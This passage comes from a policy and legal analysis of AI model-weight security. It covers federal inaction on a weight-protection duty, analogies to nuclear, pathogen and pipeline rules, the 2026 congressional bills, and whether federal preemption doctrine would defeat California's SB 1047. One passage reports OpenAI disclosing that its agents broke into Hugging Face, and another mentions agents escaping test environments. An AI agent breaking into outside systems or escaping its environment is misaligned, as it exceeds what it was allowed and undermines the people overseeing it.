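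This record supports Wiener's prediction that Congress would not act soon. It also lends some support to OpenAI's position, because the Romney framework shows that senators had a federal weight-security standard in mind when California was debating its own. In April 2024 a company could reasonably have preferred to wait for one national standard, but by January 2025 it would have had no particular standard to wait for.

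### Voluntary promises and the fear of slowing American companies

Presidents Biden and Trump both relied on voluntary commitments, but for different reasons. The promises the Biden White House collected in 2023 were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, and Biden asked Congress to legislate. California's bill would therefore have done what the White House said it eventually wanted, but sooner.

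The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* reports that in February 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said a coming security policy would ensure "that security is not viewed as a friction point for innovation". He wanted security built into American AI from the start. That goal is compatible with a legal duty, but the administration did not propose one.

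The White House also did not ask Congress for a rule requiring developers to protect their weights. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* lists six subjects on which the White House sought laws in March 2026, among them child safety, free speech, intellectual property and the displacement of state AI laws. None of the six was the security of model weights. The nearest request was for defence and intelligence agencies to become better at assessing frontier models and to consult their developers. Mondaq's *Takeaways From The White House’s Framework For Artificial Intelligence* places this request in the context of recent reports that rivals were distilling American models, so the administration was considering the loss of valuable AI but still left developers to manage their own security.

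In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same week that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* described Trump as encouraging "self-policing" and bristling at anything that might hinder an industry he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market.

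These reasons are documented, but they all date from after SB 1047's defeat and concern regulation in general. They cannot explain why no federal duty existed in August 2024, when the White House had different views. They also apply poorly to weight security. A president who wants American companies to stay ahead of China has a strong motive to stop Chinese agencies from copying their models, and the Trump administration was willing to interrupt Anthropic's business worldwide when it saw a security risk. Congress also passed, and Trump signed, a law directing the Pentagon to write security requirements for the weights of the AI it buys.

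The change of administration matters a great deal to the supporters' argument. In 2024 they could say that the federal government had not yet acted on a danger it recognised. A supporter of a similar state law in 2026 has to admit that the president prefers voluntary measures and wants fewer state rules, but can still argue that the federal objection is to slowing companies down, and that a narrow duty to guard weights would slow them less than most AI laws. Whether a state may legally act on that view is a separate question.

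### Unfinished standards

A legislator who wanted to require good weight security in 2024 would have had trouble defining it. RAND published its security levels only that May and warned that they were not a standard. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, first agree on the most important kinds of protective work and then draw up a detailed catalogue of controls. This recommendation is good evidence that no such catalogue existed yet.

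Much of the content for a rule did exist, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security says that ordinary security practices, from written policies to physical protection, are as basic to frontier AI as to other software, and that developers must add new measures for the risks particular to frontier AI. Congress could have required the ordinary practices at once and left the new measures for later. It has often written security laws for industries that lacked a finished standard, usually by stating the result it wanted and telling an agency to fill in the details.

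Immature standards would therefore have made a federal rule vague at first, but they do less to explain why there was none. SB 1047 took the usual approach of setting a general standard and letting a state agency add detail later. Opponents could fairly reply that NIST was better placed than California to write that detail. That is a good reason for a state to copy federal standards once they exist, but a weaker reason to require nothing in the meantime.

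### The quarrel over open-weight models

In 2024 the federal debate over model weights was mostly about whether developers should be allowed to publish them. Biden's order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models whose weights are widely available. NTIA's report of 30 July 2024, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended against restricting publication for the time being. It found that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, judge it against agreed thresholds and be ready to act if the risks grew.

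NTIA assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By that test, publishing a model does little harm if people could find the same information in a library.

NTIA's recommendation does not apply to theft. A security duty only holds a developer to its own decision to keep its weights private. A law can leave other developers free to give up control by publishing theirs, and this takes a single exemption for published models, like the one the Commerce Department included six months later in its export rule for weights.

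Still, the quarrel probably made any rule about weights harder to pass. Researchers and start-ups who depended on free models distrusted bills that mentioned weights, and Representative Lofgren's objection to SB 1047's shutdown duty shows how easily a limited clause could look like an attack on open release. Requiring companies to protect their weights is also awkward when others publish comparable ones. On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA's report, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it presented as a rival to the best closed models. An official asked to punish a company for letting thieves copy a model of roughly equal ability might have questioned whether the theft had harmed the public.

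A duty to secure weights is valuable only for models that are well ahead of the freely available ones, or dangerous in ways those are not. NTIA's reasoning therefore supports a duty that depends on how much a model adds to existing dangers. SB 1047's duty depended on this only in part.

### Trust in commercial self-interest

Officials may also have believed that companies would protect their weights without a law, because the weights are their most valuable files. The evidence is indirect. The 2023 commitments described unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which appealed to companies' commercial interest. The companies' own policies are also consistent with this explanation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists measures to keep unauthorised people from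 the weights as a shared element.

Twelve policies show that developers accept the need for security, but not that they provide as much of it as the country needs. The federal government has mistakenly trusted companies' own incentives before, with a more dangerous material. When private companies began to handle enriched uranium in the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission relied largely on the uranium's high price to motivate them to protect it. In 1965, a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Nobody has established whether anyone stole it. The commission appointed a panel to review its approach, and over the following years it imposed rules on guards, barriers and transport.

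If federal officials did trust developers' self-interest in 2024, the supporters had a good answer and could have used the uranium case to illustrate it. Their argument addresses this explanation better than the others.

### What prompted federal duties in other industries

Uranium is one of several dangerous things that private organisations hold under federal security rules. Knowing what prompted each rule helps to decide which of the explanations above mattered most.

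| Private holder | What prompted the duty | Source of the power | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear licensees** | Missing uranium in 1965; fear of terrorism in the 1970s and after 2001 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Guard against a threat that the regulator describes |
| **Laboratories with select agents** | A mail order of plague bacteria in 1995; the anthrax letters of 2001 | Acts of 1996 and 2002 | Register, submit staff for vetting, follow a security plan, report theft or loss |
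| **Major pipelines** | The Colonial ransomware attack of May 2021 | Transport security act of 2001 | Report incidents and protect control systems |
| **High-risk chemical plants** | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Spending act of 2006, later replaced; lapsed in July 2023 | Meet performance standards that rose with the risk |

The pipeline case shows how much existing authority matters. Criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and the company shut down the line that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been able to issue security directives since 2001 but had given pipeline companies only voluntary guidelines. It issued its first binding pipeline directive 20 days after the attack, without waiting for a mature standard. A second directive in July required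 specific protections. Companies found it too rigid, and in 2022 the agency rewrote it to require results rather than particular measures.

However, neither legal authority nor an alarming event had been enough by itself. The TSA did not use its authority over pipelines for nearly 20 years, until fuel ran short, and the Atomic Energy Commission had broad authority for a decade before the loss at Apollo. After the attack at Aliquippa, water systems still had no general federal cybersecurity standard, because the EPA lacked a secure legal basis and Congress did not provide one.

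The closest parallel to regulating model weights is the regulation of select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health or agriculture. In 1995 a man in Ohio with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a private supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of such agents between laboratories, but the rules did not cover laboratories that kept agents without transferring them. Congress closed that gap in 2002, after anthrax spores mailed to politicians and journalists killed five people. Since then, laboratories have had to register the agents they hold and have a security plan good enough to protect them against theft as well as accidental release.

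By early 2025, federal law on weights was where the law on dangerous pathogens had been in 1996. It regulated sending weights abroad but did not require developers to keep them safe. The comparison is imperfect because a pathogen can kill people directly, while a stolen model does harm only if someone uses it against a vulnerable target. The Justice Department also eventually concluded that the anthrax came from a scientist at an army laboratory, so Congress had placed a duty on private holders in response to a crime that began in a government laboratory.

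Chemical plants are the exception to the pattern, because Congress acted before any terrorist had attacked an American plant. Officials feared such an attack after September 2001, and five years later Congress let the Department of Homeland Security require security at plants that held dangerous chemicals. The department could not reject a plant's plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, so plants could choose how to reach the required result. The programme covered more than 3,000 sites. In July 2023 the House voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed.

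In August 2024, no agency had a power ready to use to protect AI weights, and no public disaster had involved stolen weights. The pipeline rule had needed both a ready power and a disaster. The closest thing to a warning about AI was the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, which led to no known catastrophe. This comparison covers only five industries, four of which ended up with a federal duty, so it can't show how often a danger goes unregulated. But the lack of a ready power and a disaster fits the timing of the AI proposals better than immature standards or the dispute over open models, because neither of those is unique to AI.

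Opponents of SB 1047 can also point to the nuclear rules. Under a federal regulation dating from 1967, nuclear plants need not be designed to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. That job belongs to the armed forces. If a reactor's owner may leave defense against hostile states to the federal government, a software company might expect to do the same. But spying differs from armed attack, and federal rules do require private contractors with classified information to protect it against foreign intelligence services. In return, the government warns the contractors about threats and vets their staff, neither of which SB 1047 provided for.

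### The proposals of 2026 as a test

If Congress had held back because nothing frightening had happened, a frightening event should have led to bills about whatever went wrong. Events in the summer of 2026 came close to testing this. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and within two days House members had introduced two bills on frontier AI.

One was the AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would make companies keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The shutdown requirement revives one in California's SB 1047, which gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The bill uses the same threshold of $100 million of computing power, but the company offering the system must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the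 previous year. Penalties could reach $2 million a day. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill would not have covered the event that inspired it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act by Obernolte and Trahan, would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. According to WLRN, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk plans could include security for weights, as they do under the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte.

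Moran had also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about several kinds of incident, including theft of their weights or unauthorised access to them, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would have to report a theft even if nobody had been hurt, so the bill would close the gap in the state laws. But it would not require anyone to prevent a theft.

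The American AI Security Act, despite its title, is mainly about testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) announced it on 18 September 2026, which Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, gives as the date of introduction. They formally introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the bill, a developer would give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations first, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

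None of the provisions MeriTalk describes specifies how a developer should store its weights. The NSA could perhaps recommend better storage as a condition of release, but by then the weights would have existed for months. The bill illustrates that Congress is concerned mainly with dangerous models reaching users, and much less with theft.

Other plans from that autumn have the same emphasis. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care could eventually include reasonable security, much as SB 1047's did. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have NIST write standards for systems that could cause catastrophes and have auditors check compliance (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier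 AI*). Its list of dangers includes agents escaping from test environments but not the theft of model weights. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation, and lets the government block a model only through a federal judge.

The clearest federal plan for protecting weights is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November that is not a bill and has no named author or sponsor. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a scale of hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks, with full access to the companies'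 models and buildings. They would test, among other things, whether a developer's safeguards protect each model from theft.

The document justifies this with the comparisons in the table above. It argues that because companies do not decide for themselves how to secure nuclear material or handle deadly pathogens, they should not decide how to secure the most dangerous AI. The argument is reasonable, but it omits the losses and attacks that came before the nuclear and pathogen rules. The plan also does not specify what would happen to a commercial developer that was honest with its examiners but slow to fix weak security. Its proposed penalties, which appear in a part about military AI, are for companies that hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems.

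None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings where both parties are interested, though divided government makes the outcome uncertain. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House.

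A rule on weight security may be easier to pass than other AI rules. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that nobody in Congress wants China to steal American models, and that a law could make companies fix their security before they train anything more powerful. He thinks China may already be stealing weights but offers no evidence. He also suggests attaching AI measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence act. The Pentagon's requirement for its suppliers became law this way in 2025.

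## Can a state law that shares a federal aim still intrude on federal power?

A state law can pursue the same goal as the federal government and still intrude on federal power. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that put economic pressure on Burma's military government, even though Congress had chosen to do the same. SB 1047's supporters therefore had to show both that guarding model weights would serve national security and that a state duty to guard them would not upset any federal decision. The second was fairly easy to show in August 2024, when the federal government had decided almost nothing about how private companies store weights. It has become a little harder since, mainly because of a law on the Pentagon's suppliers and a president who opposes most state regulation of AI.

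### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law prevail when it clashes with state law. Lawyers call this effect preemption. Some invented federal rules on model weights illustrate the forms it can take:

- Express preemption: Congress writes that no state may regulate the security of AI models.
- Field preemption: Congress creates a licensing system for AI security so complete that courts infer it left no room for the states.
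- Conflict through impossibility: a federal rule requires developers to keep a backup of their weights at a second site, and a state law forbids it.
- Obstacle preemption: Congress chooses a moderate level of security to avoid slowing research, and a state demands much more. A developer could obey both laws, but the state would have undone the compromise.

Obstacle preemption is the hardest kind to predict because judges must first work out what Congress was trying to achieve. Tyner (2020) reports in *Case Summary* that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch want the Supreme Court to abandon it. No majority has agreed, so states must still account for it.

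### Massachusetts and Burma

In June 1996 Massachusetts generally barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which banned most aid and let the president ban new American investment if repression continued, but did not restrict ordinary contracts for goods and services. The president could waive any sanction to protect national security, and Congress told him to develop a common strategy with other countries. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group with 34 members on the state's blacklist, sued, and the courts blocked the Massachusetts law.

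In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), a state argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that its law did not conflict with a federal law because the two had the same goal and some companies could obey both. All nine justices voted against the state. Justice David Souter wrote for the majority that a "common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means".

Souter found that the state's methods interfered with the federal plan in three ways. The president could offer to lift federal sanctions if Burma's rulers behaved better, but he could not lift the state's, so he had less to bargain with. Massachusetts also penalized dealings that Congress had deliberately left legal, which raised the pressure above the level Congress had chosen. Finally, the European Union and Japan had complained about the state law to the World Trade Organization, and American diplomats had to address that law when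 they wanted to discuss Burma.

Massachusetts also pointed out that Congress had known about its law and had not overridden it. Souter answered that Congress's silence is ambiguous. Supporters of SB 1047 therefore could not treat congressional inaction as permission, though they could say that Congress had passed nothing for the bill to conflict with.

The ruling did not count a shared aim against a state law. Souter discussed an earlier case where the Court upheld an Indiana securities law that furthered the federal policy of protecting investors, after checking that the law's means did not conflict with federal law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well Meaning Mischief* (2000) notes that *Crosby* rested on narrow grounds. The Court compared two overlapping laws and declined to decide how far a state may affect foreign relations where Congress has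 passed no law.

### Insurance policies and nuclear plants

Three years later California lost a similar case, even though no act of Congress conflicted with its law. To help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on unpaid insurance policies, a 1999 state law required insurers to disclose every policy that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licence to do business in the state. President Clinton also wanted survivors and heirs to be paid, but through negotiation. In July 2000 he signed an agreement under which the German government and German companies would put 10 billion marks into a compensation fund, and insurance claims would go to a voluntary international commission.

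The agreement contained no clause displacing state law, but a deputy Treasury secretary had warned California in November 1999 that its law was damaging the commission and might derail the talks. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), five justices held that California's law had to give way to the president's foreign policy. The majority wrote that the state had used "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", and refused to consider which approach would work better. It also thought California's own interest was weak, because the law singled out policies sold in Europe at least 55 years earlier and so was hardly ordinary consumer protection.

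*Garamendi* counts against SB 1047 more than *Crosby* does, because in 2024 the White House was also relying on companies' voluntary promises. But *Garamendi* was decided 5–4, and the dissenters would have upheld the law because no formal federal policy condemned disclosure laws like California's. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described this line of cases as narrow and concerned with presidents settling claims involving foreign countries. It refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas law.

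In nuclear regulation, sharing the federal aim can count against a state law. California had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators, so a state ban meant to prevent radiation accidents would have been invalid. California's ban survived because the Court accepted that its purpose was economic. Without a disposal site, spent fuel could pile up until a plant had to shut down, making its electricity expensive and unreliable, and Congress had left the cost and reliability of electricity to the states.

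California won that case because its reason for the law differed from the federal one. The Court applied the same logic to immigration in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), when it struck down a state crime that copied a federal duty to carry registration papers. If Congress took over the field of AI security, a state could not save its rule by showing that it helped achieve the federal aim. SB 1047 could not have relied on the economic argument California made in the earlier case, because the bill's opening findings are about public safety.

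### Federal decisions not to act

Unlike the earlier cases, *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) involved a federal decision not to act. Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 after falling from a motorboat and being struck by the propeller. Her husband sued the motor's manufacturer, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had decided in 1990, after an 18-month study, not to require such guards, and the manufacturer argued that this decision prevented a state court from effectively requiring one.

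The justices unanimously rejected the argument. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Coast Guard had found only that the evidence did not meet the strict conditions for a federal rule, not that guards were unsafe or that states should not regulate the matter. However, the justices accepted that a federal decision not to regulate something can displace state law if it amounts to an authoritative judgement that nobody should regulate it.

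The reasoning in *Sprietsma* helps SB 1047 more than the result does. The husband sued for damages, and the federal boating law expressly preserved such claims. The same law also barred state safety regulations that differed from federal ones, so a state statute requiring propeller guards might well have failed. Federal law contained no similar bar on state AI regulations.

In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Kansas's convictions of three men for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. The men, who lacked permission to work in the United States, argued that federal immigration law left such prosecutions to federal authorities. The Court ruled against them 5–4. In an opinion summarised by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2020), Justice Samuel Alito explained that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences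 of federal officers".

Federal authorities had helped with all three prosecutions and supported Kansas in court. SCOTUSblog therefore considers the remark about federal preferences unnecessary to the result, and a later court could give it less weight. Still, five justices clearly stated that a federal official's objection to a state law is not enough to invalidate it.

### The weight-security duty in August 2024

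If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a challenge to its weight-security duty on these grounds would probably have failed. No act of Congress barred states from regulating AI security, and federal programmes came nowhere near regulating the whole field. The nearest federal statute, the Economic Espionage Act, expressly leaves other state and federal remedies in place. A developer could also have obeyed both sets of rules by guarding its weights as California required and describing its defences to the Commerce Department.

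States have long regulated how companies protect data. California passed a law in 2004 requiring businesses to take reasonable care of residents' personal information, regardless of who might try to steal it. The settlement with Equifax over its data breach penalized the company for its own carelessness and did not affect American policy towards China, even though prosecutors later blamed Chinese soldiers for the theft. A suit against an AI developer that guarded its weights badly could likewise penalize the developer without affecting foreign policy.

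The opponents' best legal argument would have come from *Garamendi*. The White House had chosen voluntary commitments, and California would have replaced them with penalties. But the commitments were promises by American companies about their own conduct, not agreements with a foreign government, and the companies had agreed to them only until regulation took effect. California also received no known federal warning like the one in *Garamendi*. Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, but their letter had no legal force.

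The Commerce Department's July 2024 report on open-weight models, which an opponent could also have cited, did not concern theft. Like the Coast Guard's decision, it rested on a lack of evidence and left the question open.

Even without a conflicting federal statute, a state law can be challenged for burdening commerce between the states, because courts have long read Congress's power over that commerce as a limit on state laws. SB 1047 was open to this objection because it would have affected developers far outside California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. SB 1047's weight-security duty would have been at least as easy to defend, since it applied equally to companies from California and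 elsewhere.

### Guarding weights and choosing who may have them

A state law requiring developers to guard weights is easier to defend than one deciding which foreigners may receive them. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep out anyone they had not authorized, whether that person worked for a domestic gang or a foreign government. It would have let developers choose their own customers, partners and employees within the limits of federal export law.

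If California had instead forbidden developers to send weights to China, or had required its own licence for sending them to any foreign country, the law would look much like the one in *Crosby*. Export law lets federal officials decide which countries and companies may receive sensitive technology, and change those decisions as relations change. A state ban would remain in force after the president relaxed the federal one, and he could not offer to lift the state ban in a negotiation.

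The two kinds of rule can overlap on staff access. Good security includes deciding who may open the weight files, and a state official might conclude that a reasonable developer would exclude all Chinese citizens. In June 2026 the Commerce Department expressly let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. A state order to exclude those employees would have contradicted that decision, and possibly federal law on discrimination in hiring. The state could avoid the problem by requiring background checks, logs and a second person's approval for every employee with access.

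Enforcement after a theft could also affect diplomacy. The state's Attorney General might accuse a country in open court of stealing a model while the president was negotiating with that country or trying to hide what American intelligence knew. But the state could prove its case by showing only that the required protections were missing, and leave any accusation to the federal government.

### What the deference clauses could achieve

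SB 1047's provisions on federal guidance, federal contracts and preemption could have reduced conflicts with federal law, but they could not have made a conflicting duty valid, because a state's promise to respect the limits of federal power does not determine what those limits are.

The guidance provision would have made a direct clash less likely, since developers and courts would have started from NIST's advice. But developers only had to "consider" that advice. If NIST had recommended modest protections and a California court had found that reasonable care required more, the court could have enforced the stricter standard. That would have been lawful as long as NIST's advice remained only advice. If Congress had instead made NIST's level a deliberate compromise between security and speed, the stricter state standard could have become an obstacle to that compromise, even with the duty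 to consider NIST's advice.

The contract exemption had a similar gap because it applied only where a duty would "strictly conflict" with a contract's terms, meaning that a supplier could not comply with both. In *Crosby*, Massachusetts lost even though some companies could comply with both the state and federal laws. A federal agency might object that California's rules made a supplier slower or more expensive, even if the supplier could obey them. The exemption would not have covered that complaint, so the agency would have needed a federal law to support it.

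The preemption provision would have been most useful if a court had found only part of the chapter preempted. It withdrew the chapter only "to the extent" that federal law displaced it, so a judge who found a conflict with one duty would have had a good reason to leave the others in force. For example, if the duty to report incidents had conflicted with a federal secrecy rule, the duty to guard the weights could have continued.

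### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which made it federal policy to have a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and it directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. This financial pressure can work even if no state law is found invalid.

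The Attorney General set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), says the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy. The memorandum allows challenges on the grounds that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that task force members would consult David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, about which laws to challenge.

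Neither the order nor the task force displaced any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the administration was trying to do through lawsuits what Congress had done by statute for airlines and vehicle emissions. The government still had to find a state law with a legal defect and persuade a judge to block it.

Its first target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's law was the only state law the order had singled out.

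In its press release on the Colorado case, the department claimed that the state's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in how AI treats people of different races and sexes while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity. That argument would be of little use against a duty to secure model weights, since a rule about locks, passwords and encryption does not classify anyone by race or sex.

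By early December 2026, the federal government was not publicly known to have sued over the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Those laws also have some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

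Congress has come closer to displacing these laws than the courts have. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models, in a large budget bill. The ban would very likely have covered a duty to secure model weights. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The White House asked Congress again in March 2026 to override state AI laws, but by early December Congress had not done so.

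Federal officials have not mentioned weight security in their objections to state AI laws. The objections in the task force's memorandum are to "50 different regulatory regimes" and the burden on start-ups, and officials have attacked laws that they think force AI to give untruthful answers. The December order listed some subjects that a future federal law should leave to the states, such as child safety and the states' own purchases of AI, but weight security was not among them. If Congress adopted the president's plan, it could therefore abolish a state duty to guard weights without anyone having argued that the duty was harmful.

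### A similar duty in late 2026

If a state passed SB 1047's weight-security duty now, it would probably still survive, though its opponents would have better arguments than in 2024. They could point first to the December order, which openly opposes state regulation, unlike the Coast Guard's decision. But the order expresses a policy, and *Garcia* gives priority to laws. Congress also hasn't given any agency general power over how private developers store their weights, which helps explain why no federal duty exists. Without that power, an agency would struggle to claim that it had authoritatively decided to leave the subject unregulated, so the executive branch would find it hard to block a state duty.

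The administration could try to rely on *Garamendi* by describing American leadership in AI as foreign policy. The majority said that Congress's silence does not imply disapproval of a president's actions in foreign policy and national security. But the president in that case had signed agreements with particular countries, and officials could explain how California was endangering those agreements. States could regulate very little if almost any rule that raised an American company's costs interfered with foreign policy. The argument would become serious if the president made an agreement with another country on securing AI models and a state law undermined it.

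Section 1513, the 2025 law on security for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, is the most plausible source of conflict. In it, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to weigh better protection against slower AI development, and to tailor the requirements narrowly. A developer could argue that a stricter state rule for the same weights upsets that balance, as Massachusetts upset the balance in the federal sanctions on Burma. The state could answer that Congress was deciding what the Pentagon should require as a buyer, and that a buyer's terms seldom prevent legislatures from requiring more. The state's argument seems stronger while the Pentagon has no binding framework. Once it has one, the outcome will depend on the framework's wording, and a state would be wise to exempt weights that already meet the Pentagon's requirements.

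The enacted state laws are even safer, because they mainly require developers to publish and follow their own practices. But they raise a free speech question that a pure security duty would avoid. The December order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information, and a requirement to publish a safety framework is more open to that objection than a requirement to guard a server.

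### Intrusion in practice

A state law can be valid and still interfere with federal work. OpenAI's complaint in 2024 was closer to this concern, as it warned that California would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts.

Duplicated audits would make the shortage worse. Suppose an audit of one developer's weight security takes five specialists two months, or ten months of work in total. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 developers, and auditing that many once a year would occupy 12.5 specialists full time. Three states would need 37.5 specialists if they insisted on separate audits, but only 12.5 if they accepted one another's results. The audit's staffing and length are invented, but they suggest that the number of specialists needed depends much more on whether governments share audits than on whether a state requires one at all.

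SB 1047 had no clause that accepted a federal or out-of-state audit in place of its own. The Illinois law is better designed in this respect because it lets the state accept equivalent federal requirements. No federal audit existed in 2024 to duplicate, so the missing clause would have caused trouble only later.

Conflicting standards would be a bigger problem for secrecy than for storage. If an intelligence agency privately warned a company about a new method of attack, the company might have to change its defences without telling a state auditor why. The auditor could then report an unexplained departure from the company's written protocol. Giving state auditors security clearances would solve this, but only the federal government can grant them.

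Practical difficulties of this kind can matter in court. In *Crosby* the justices relied on testimony from federal officials that the Massachusetts law was making their diplomacy harder, because Congress had assigned them that diplomacy. If Congress assigned a federal agency to inspect AI developers, and the agency could show that state audits were taking its inspectors or exposing its secrets, that evidence could support a preemption claim. In August 2024 no agency had such a task. OpenAI's warning about experts was therefore a reason for California to design its audits carefully, but it would not have given a judge grounds to strike down the bill.
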